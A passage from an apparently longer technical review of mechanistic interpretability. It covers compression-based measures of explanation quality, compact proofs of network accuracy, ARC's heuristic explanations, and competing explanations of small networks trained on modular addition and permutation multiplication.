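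A short description shows that a probe can easily extract the labels from the activations. It is not evidence that the network uses them, because the data contain nothing about what later layers do.

### Choosing the size of a feature dictionary

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to have as few features active at once as possible. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that they should minimise description length instead. An upper estimate of the number of bits per token is

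L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits needed to give each one's strength, and D is the number of features in the autoencoder's dictionary. For one published autoencoder for GPT-2, L₀ is 65, B is 7 and D is 25,000, which gives about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance in the activations.

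The other extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry is active for any text, so this lookup table is as sparse as possible. Naming the entry takes 1,999 bits and giving its strength takes another 7, for a total of 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, which is 7 times 1,999, but their formula adds the two numbers.) By this count, the lookup table is worse than the autoencoder but better than the raw activations. But the formula understates the lookup table's description length because it leaves out the dictionary. That omission is reasonable for 25,000 features, because the bits needed to describe them become negligible when spread over enough text, but the lookup table's dictionary would have about 10⁶⁰² entries.

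The team also trained autoencoders directly on images of handwritten digits and compared versions with the same reconstruction error. The version with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits can share. Sparser versions memorised whole digits, and denser ones used small fragments.

Description length also helps decide when a combination of two features deserves its own entry. Suppose features A and B are each active half the time, independently of each other. Describing them separately takes two bits. Using three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together, reduces the average number of active entries from 1 to 0.75 but lengthens the description to 2.43 bits. Minimising description length therefore favours keeping the two original features, even though maximising sparsity would favour splitting them into three entries.

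If A and B are active together 45% of the time, the three entries take only 1.57 bits and do better on both counts. This result depends only on how often the features occur together, so a network could still process A and B separately. A similar error occurred in Olah's transcoder, which learned a single feature for a list that appeared often in its training data. The shortest description of a network's activations can therefore misrepresent its computation.

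### Dividing up the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, compress the weights instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, a few components should be enough to reproduce the network's output. Each component should also be simple, involving few layers and few directions within each layer. The aim is to minimise the description length of the components that the network uses on each input.

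Gradient descent trains the components for all three goals at once. On each batch of inputs, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the outputs, runs the network with only the top contributors, and adjusts them to bring the resulting outputs closer to the original network's. Sometimes the team also had to train the components to match the original network's hidden activations, because they might otherwise have produced the right outputs by a different computation.

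The team tried this on three small networks whose mechanisms it already had good reason to believe it knew:

- One network squeezes five inputs, most of them usually zero, through two dimensions and then reconstructs them. The method found one component per input. Each pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the corresponding weights (with an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but was about 11% too small.
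- Another uses 50 neurons to compute x + max(0, x) for each of 100 inputs, so the functions have to share neurons. The method found a component for each function, although some components also did part of the work for a second.
- A third network does the same task with its neurons divided between two layers. The components spanned both layers, as they should have, but more of them mixed two functions.

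In the network with 50 neurons, the team switched off half of the components at random. The output changed a lot when these included the components for the active inputs, and barely changed otherwise. A component can therefore be spread across neurons and layers and still correspond to one function, which a search limited to whole neurons or attention heads would miss.

These results are promising because explanations built from the weights have to depend on the network, unlike "always TRUE", which does not depend on the circuit. But the method needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings, even on toy networks. It also tests which components are sufficient on the training inputs, so it could miss a mechanism that matters only on other inputs.

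### Shorter proofs of a network's accuracy

The length of a proof that a network is accurate and the tightness of its guarantee resemble the two parts of a two-part code. A shorter proof corresponds to a shorter hypothesis, and a tighter guarantee leaves less unexplained. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used both to measure how well they understood 151 small transformers. Each had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

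The networks have one attention head and no MLP. The team found from the weights that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The position of the numbers hardly matters. The direct path, which lets the last number affect the output without going through the head, hardly matters either.

There are about 16.8 million possible sequences of four numbers, and a brute-force proof runs the network on every one. A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. For a given largest number and last number, if the network is right whenever the remaining smaller numbers are all the same, it is also right when they differ. The proof therefore checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so the team calls it cubic. Even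 shorter proofs use the fact that the head attends more to larger numbers. They treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case and assume that the worst possible combination of them appears.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder treatment of attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

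The last column estimates how many free parameters someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Using the mechanism reduced this number from about a billion to about 8,000 and made the proof tens of millions of times shorter. This is evidence that the team understood something real about the weights, since a false claim about how the network works would not have allowed them to skip cases in the proof.

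The guarantee also tended to be tighter when the explanation was more faithful. Several proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantees were tighter for networks that followed this rule more closely. In the clearest case, how closely they followed it accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

### Errors that add up in the worst way

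The guarantees in the table fall far below the networks' real accuracy because a proof must hold no matter how the parts it leaves unexplained behave. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as replacing unexplained activations with the worst possible ones, whereas causal scrubbing replaces them with random ones.

Suppose 100 small errors each add or subtract 0.01. If they are independent, their sum is typically about 0.1. A proof that uses only their size must allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 1. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified each of the matrices behind the head's attention separately. The combined error was small in practice, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the combined error stays so far below the worst case. If so, even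 someone who fully understood a network's structure might have no short proof of its accuracy.

ARC concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. Mathematicians cannot prove that each digit appears equally often in π, but they can estimate that a tenth of the digits are 0 by assuming the digits have no structure. ARC's "heuristic explanations" use the same kind of reasoning. They assume that parts of a network are independent unless someone points out a connection. For the networks that find the largest number, this approach gave estimates much closer to the real accuracy than the proofs did.

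A heuristic explanation can be wrong. ARC gives the example of a neuron that detects curves and passes the information to a later neuron. It says researchers may reasonably assume that no "anti-curve" neuron cancels the signal if nobody has found one. In GPT-2 small, however, the negative name movers work against the heads that copy the right name, so the same assumption would have been wrong there before anyone found them.

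### Networks with a few hundred parameters

In 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters to test whether anyone can fully understand a small network. ARC says an explanation gives full understanding if its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network.

One ten-parameter network receives two numbers and must give the position of the second largest, which here is the smaller one. It fails about once in 13,000 tries. ARC showed that the difference between its two logits is always one number times a positive multiplier minus the other number times another positive multiplier, and that these multipliers differ across six regions of the input plane. Correct answers require the two multipliers to be almost equal in two of the regions, while in the other four it matters only which is larger.

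The explanation takes about 40 bits. Of these, 14 are for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 are for checking which multiple is larger in four regions, and 22 are for checking that, in the other two, the multiples agree to within one part in 2,048. ARC used these facts to calculate an error rate very close to the measured one. It considers 40 bits a plausible figure for how much selection had to happen during training, and so thinks it fully understands this network.

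The same approach failed on a network with 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC found that some neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest when one position is left out. It used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its design. In Craver's terms, the handmade network is a how-possibly model. A reader of ARC's post later found a formula that accounted for 99.2% of the variation in how four of the neurons affect the next step, but could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern.

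When ARC released these networks, it was already concentrating on a more practical test, which is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights more accurately than running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* made this ARC's main goal. Such an estimate is not allowed to assume that untested inputs will turn out like tested ones, so a good result cannot come from fitting a sample.

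ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a success of this kind in May 2026. For networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, its methods sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. They pass an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of individual inputs. According to the accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the benefit should be greatest for events too rare to appear in a sample.

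The methods depend on the weights being random, so applying them to trained networks remains an open problem. They also produce numbers rather than an algorithm a person could follow. ARC accepts that its approach may not count as interpretability.

### Where bit counts can mislead

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 is simple (1/10) and 0.02234 is complex (1,117/50,000), although 0.1 has no exact finite binary expansion. The two formulas for XOR each use three gates if NOT is free. If NOT also counts, (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) is the shorter formula, even though the network that subtracts its inputs cannot be computing XOR that way.

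In theory, changing from one general-purpose programming language to another alters every description length by at most a fixed amount, because a program can translate between them. That amount is negligible for very large amounts of data. But this limit helps little when the explanation takes only 23 or 40 bits, since the translator could easily be longer.

Surprise accounting has the same difficulty with its reference class, the circuits or networks we regard as typical. ARC counted one bit for noticing the final OR because it treated AND and OR as equally likely. If 90% of typical circuits ended in an OR, noticing it would add only 0.15 bits. ARC also counted bits for each gate that fitted the pattern, but none for choosing that pattern from the others it might have looked for. Someone who tries a thousand patterns and reports the best should add about ten bits for the choice. This is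 the correction for multiple comparisons that the dead-salmon study lacked, and readers can make it only if they know how many patterns the researcher tried.

The true mechanism may also take longer to describe than a false one. Training isn't guaranteed to find a simple solution, and the indirect object circuit, with its backup and negative heads, is much more complicated than a three-step rule. A two-part code includes a detail only if the detail saves more bits than are needed to describe it. Suppose a component takes 50 bits to describe, matters on one prompt in a million, and saves three bits each time. The shortest description will omit it until the data contains about 17 million prompts. Someone worried about rare failures would want to know about that component much sooner.

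Total length also fails to separate structure from noise. A string of random digits needs a very long description, although the only interesting thing about it is that it is random. ARC has therefore become interested in sophistication, which measures only the length of the part of the description that specifies the structure. One of its researchers admitted in 2026 that the organisation did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use such structure.

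### Other virtues of an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, qualities that make one explanation better than another. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesians ask how probable an explanation was before the evidence came in and how well it predicts that evidence. Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in suggesting new research. The physicist David Deutsch prefers explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that we cannot change their details without ruining them. In the nomological tradition, good explanations derive what happened from general laws.

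Whether an explanation is hard to vary is especially relevant when it has many free parameters. ARC's explanation of its circuit is hard to vary, because changing a single gate in the pattern would break the argument that the output is always TRUE. The proposal that h₁ already holds XOR is easy to vary, because its defender could just as easily have made another proposal fit by deciding that an activation of 2 means true. Scope also matters, because a 100-bit explanation that applies to ten networks may be better than ten separate 20-bit explanations, which total 200 bits. We would miss this difference if we scored each network alone.

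Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared the field's methods by these standards and considered compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the virtues. They also concluded that researchers need a clearer definition of simplicity. A list of virtues leaves researchers the freedom that description length was supposed to control, because it does not specify how much accuracy is worth giving up for broader scope or a simpler account. Researchers who set those priorities after comparing their hypotheses can choose priorities that favour the hypothesis they prefer.

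## Rival explanations of networks trained on group multiplication

Most proposed mechanisms have no serious competitor, because only one team has studied the network closely. But several teams have explained nearly identical small networks, trained on modular addition and related tasks, in different ways, each with supporting experiments. We can therefore see which kinds of evidence distinguished between the explanations.

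Modular addition works like a clock. With a modulus of 12, the numbers run from 0 to 11 and then start again, so 10 + 3 = 1.

### Adding by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The model saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, memorised them, and only much later began to get the other pairs right. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

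They proposed that the finished network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. With a modulus of 12, each number is 30° further round the circle, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

1. The number 10 becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1).
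2. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This is the point at 30°, which is 390° minus a full turn.
3. Each possible answer gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The right answer has only a small lead, so the network repeats the calculation with other step sizes, or frequencies, and adds up the scores. With steps of 150° instead of 30°, the answers 0 and 2 each score −0.87. Across the two sets of scores, the right answer gets a total of 2 and no other answer gets more than 1. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies.

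Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies throughout the network. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the embeddings, the activations that first represent each number, and later parts of the network used five of them. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activations. The logits depended on ten directions in the MLP's activations, and the values along these directions closely followed the cosine and sine of the summed angle at the five frequencies. Removing any of these frequencies from the logits made the network perform worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

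*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a model that generates an image of the answer.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the clock and found a second one, the pizza, in very similar networks. The pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, 0.26 from the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 1 lies in the same direction at 0.97, and the midpoint of 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction at 0.71. All three pairs add up to 1 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on a line 15° further round. The network can therefore find the answer by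 finding which line is closest to the midpoint, as if the circle were cut into thin slices.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) points out that the pizza algorithm only adds the embeddings, whereas the clock algorithm has to multiply parts of them. The pizza algorithm also needs absolute values, but two neurons are enough to compute each one.

The pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 5 and 11, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. This weakness appears in the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c:

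clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the step size, and the extra factor in the pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. A network can compensate for this factor by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues compared a normal transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed, using a modulus of 59. They measured how similarly the logits respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The pizza algorithm averages the embeddings, so the responses should be the same. They also measured how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its overall variation. This ratio should be low for the pizza algorithm, because its logit for the right answer depends on a − b.

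| | Fixed attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of responses to the two embeddings | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Relative variation among pairs with the same difference | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

When the team kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits. The clock formula still explained about 75%, because the two formulas share a factor. Much of Nanda and colleagues' evidence would also fit a pizza network, which likewise uses circles, a few frequencies, and the cosine and sine of the summed angle.

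Networks shifted from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as Zhong and colleagues gave them more control over their attention weights. But only 34% of the team's one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, most of which the team did not explain.

### One mechanism or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They relate it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. The sum 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either 3 or 4, so the answer modulo 12 is 1. A network could have neurons that each respond to one remainder, and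 output the answer that matches all the remainders.

When the modulus is prime, as 59 and 113 are, this does not work exactly. McCracken and colleagues propose that each neuron instead responds to a group of answers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and a few together identify it. They prove that neurons respond to such groups if their inputs follow a sine wave of a single frequency. In clock networks, pizza networks and simpler ones, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

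They accept that the clock and the pizza are very different circuits, and compare them to two programs that run the same search with different data structures. They therefore disagree with Zhong and colleagues mostly about how much detail an explanation should include. The clock and the pizza are rival accounts of how a network combines two numbers, but both fit the same account of how it narrows down the answer. Predicting which sums will be difficult for a network still requires the more detailed account, because only the pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

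### Reordering objects

There are six ways to order three objects: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. We can think of each as a move that rearranges whatever is in the three places. If we swap the first two places and then the last two, ABC becomes BAC and then BCA. If we make the swaps in the opposite order, ABC becomes ACB and then CAB, so the order of the moves matters.

The six moves form a group. Combining any two gives another of the six, one of them changes nothing, and each has a move that undoes it. In a group, combining a series of moves must also give the same result however we bracket the series. Mathematicians call this way of combining moves multiplication. Modular addition also forms a group, with turns of the clock as its moves.

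Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, and Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network to multiply reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 pairs. The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron in it adds two numbers, one for each reordering in the pair, and outputs the sum if it is positive. The two teams reached different conclusions about how the network finds the combined reordering.

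### Matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are square tables of numbers. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each move so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the moves. For example, this matrix swaps the first two of three objects:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum of the diagonal, called the trace, is the number of objects that stay where they are. It is 1 for this swap and 3 for the move that changes nothing. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

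1. Look up the matrices of the two moves.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix of the combined move.
3. For each possible answer, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, and use the trace as its score. The right answer undoes the combined move completely, so it has the highest trace.

The networks use irreducible representations, which cannot be broken into smaller ones. For permutations of five objects, the most common were the "standard" representation, made of 4 × 4 matrices, and the "sign" representation, which is 1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm becomes the clock algorithm.

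In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Of the 120 dimensions available, the embeddings used only the 17 that the two representations need. The team also recovered the combined move's matrices from the hidden activations almost exactly. Removing the part of the activations that matched the standard matrix of the combined move raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

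### Cosets

Stander and colleagues proposed an explanation that involves no matrix multiplication. For example, when two moves rearrange three objects, a neuron might test whether the object that starts in first place ends up in third place. The first move takes this object to some place p, and the second move fills third place with whatever is in some place q. The object ends up in third place only if p and q are the same.

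| Place | Number for the first move, if this is p | Number for the second move, if this is q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 |

The two numbers sum to 0 only when p and q match. If the sum is positive, the neuron activates and lowers the logit of every answer that puts the object in third place. If the sum is negative, this neuron stays inactive, but a second neuron with all signs reversed activates. Other neurons test other combinations of starting and finishing places, leaving one answer.

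The moves that leave the first object in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the full one. If we follow each of these moves with a swap of the first two places, we get all the moves that take the first object to second place, and this set is a coset of the subgroup. The neuron in the table gives the same number for every move in the coset.

Stander and colleagues looked for this pattern in 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six. More than 99.2% of neurons showed it at least loosely, and for the vast majority, the numbers were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that failed even the loose standard lowered accuracy in only two of the 128 five-object networks, to 99% and 98%.

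### Evidence that fits both

Stander and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the matrix explanation and argued that most of it also fitted their own explanation. The table compares the main observations.

| Observation | Matrix explanation | Coset explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Logits follow the traces of a few representations | Predicts it | Also fits |
| Weights use only a few representations | Predicts it | Fits in part |
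| Removing the proposed components ruins performance | Predicts it | Predicts it for its own components |
| Hidden activations contain the product of the matrices | Predicts it | Stander and colleagues found this only for the sign representation |
| Neurons treat all moves in a coset alike | Does not predict it | Predicts it |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights, and neurons for different cosets do not | Does not predict it | Predicts it |

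The logits fit both explanations because a network that multiplied matrices and one that counted shared cosets could give the same scores. If a possible answer puts exactly two of the five objects in the right places, then undoing it after the correct combined move leaves those two objects where they started, so the corresponding 5 × 5 matrix has trace 2. The possible answer also shares two cosets with the right answer, one for each correctly placed object.

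The last two rows support the coset explanation but do not show that it is complete. Stander and colleagues therefore tested it with interventions, and wrote that their confidence came from these experiments. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and {0}, so these networks cannot use the coset algorithm.

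| Intervention | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, modulus 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace max(0, x) with \|x\| in every neuron | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

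Every intervention had the same kind of effect on both sets of networks. Replacing max(0, x) with |x| reduced the loss in both, a result that Stander and colleagues had counted as evidence against the matrix explanation. Wu and colleagues explain it without relying on cosets. Since max(0, x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x terms cancel when the neurons are summed, the change roughly doubles the useful activations, which lowers the loss by making a network that is already right more confident.

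The modular networks are a stricter control than networks with random weights. McCracken and colleagues might reply that the modular networks still use approximate cosets. If that is right, the interventions could support a broader claim covering both kinds of network, but still not the more specific claim about exact cosets.

### What both explanations left out

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how neurons that only add numbers and cut off negative totals could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not explained why the network uses particular numbers for each coset. With other numbers, totals that should be clearly different from zero might come close to it, and the neuron would then eliminate very little. Their explanation also constrained the output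 weights only loosely.

The missing structure is geometric. If we put three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the six ways to reorder them correspond to the six ways to rotate or reflect the triangle onto itself. Each of these has a 2 × 2 matrix that moves corners to corners. Wu and colleagues found similar sets of points in the weights of trained networks. For four objects the points can form a tetrahedron, and for five objects the standard representation has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

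Each neuron uses a pair of these points, b and b′, and a direction a. If y is the first move, x the second, and ρ(x) the matrix for x, the logit for a possible answer z is

−Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × max(0, bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

where Σ means adding up the results for every pair of points. An expression such as aᵀρ(y)b′ measures how far along the direction a the point b′ lies after the move y. In a triangle, the corners can lie at 2, 0 and −2 along a suitable direction, which gives exactly the numbers in the coset example. These numbers come from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues thought. They also depend only on which corner a point moves to, so they are the same throughout a coset.

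The new claims are about how neurons relate to each other. Neurons that use the same set of points share the direction a, every pair of points has the same total weight, and each neuron's output weights match its pair. As a result, the logit of a possible answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one.

This explanation also solved a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had reported, why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another representation whose matrices are the same size. The smallest set of points has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 of the network's 128 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

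### Turning explanations into proofs

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by converting them into compact proofs of accuracy, the method that Gross and colleagues had used on networks that find the largest of four numbers. They built an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly, and calculated the right answer's lead over the other answers in that network. They then calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must also give the right answer.

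The researchers trained 100 networks to multiply permutations of five objects. In the idealised network for the new explanation, the right answer beats the next-best answer by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of permutations, so running the network on one pair is enough to calculate that margin.

| Proof | Networks | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | All 100 | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
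| Coset explanation | All 100 | 0% | Not given |
| New explanation | All 100 | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| New explanation | The 55 with no known departure from it | 91.7% | Not given separately |

The average of 50.4% is misleading, because most guarantees were close to either 100% or 0%. For 45 of the networks, the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. Wu and colleagues describe no separate proof for the matrix explanation. That explanation leaves out how the multiplication works, so it would be hard to build an idealised network from it.

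When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many did not fit the new explanation. In some, the direction *a* varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of points were missing. All 100 networks still had the neuron patterns that the two earlier teams had reported, so those patterns did not distinguish the networks that Wu and colleagues understood from the ones they didn't. The new explanation did worse on some other groups. It failed for 78% of networks trained on the group of 60 reorderings of five objects that take an even number of swaps.

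These proofs are unusually well protected against overfitting. Each proof checks the network's weights, so a wrong explanation can lower the guarantee but cannot raise it above the network's real accuracy. This protection matters because Wu and colleagues ran the least reliable step of their search for the sets of points several times on each network and kept the version with the best guarantee. With most scores, that would give the explanation an unfair advantage. However, the running times leave out the search, and a threefold reduction compared with trying every pair is modest.

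A low guarantee is much weaker evidence than a high one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic about the parts of the network that the coset explanation does not specify. The 0% result does not show that the neurons ignore cosets, and the new explanation implies that they use them.

### How the small networks made this possible

The proofs needed an explanation that accounted for the weights precisely enough to guarantee the answers. Trying to construct them revealed where even the new explanation failed, but did not settle the choice between matrices and cosets. Ablations and matches with the logits could not reveal these failures, because a correct but incomplete description was enough to pass. A much simpler test could distinguish the clock from the pizza, since the two formulas predict different logits for pairs with different values of a − b.

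Both tests depended on small networks and a task that mathematicians already understood. Researchers could run every input, so they could compare any guarantee with each network's real accuracy. The group of permutations of five objects has only 156 subgroups and seven irreducible representations, so they could check every neuron against a complete list of candidates. They could also train a hundred copies and measure how often an explanation failed. Even with these advantages, two teams had studied the same kind of network without noticing how its neurons fit together.
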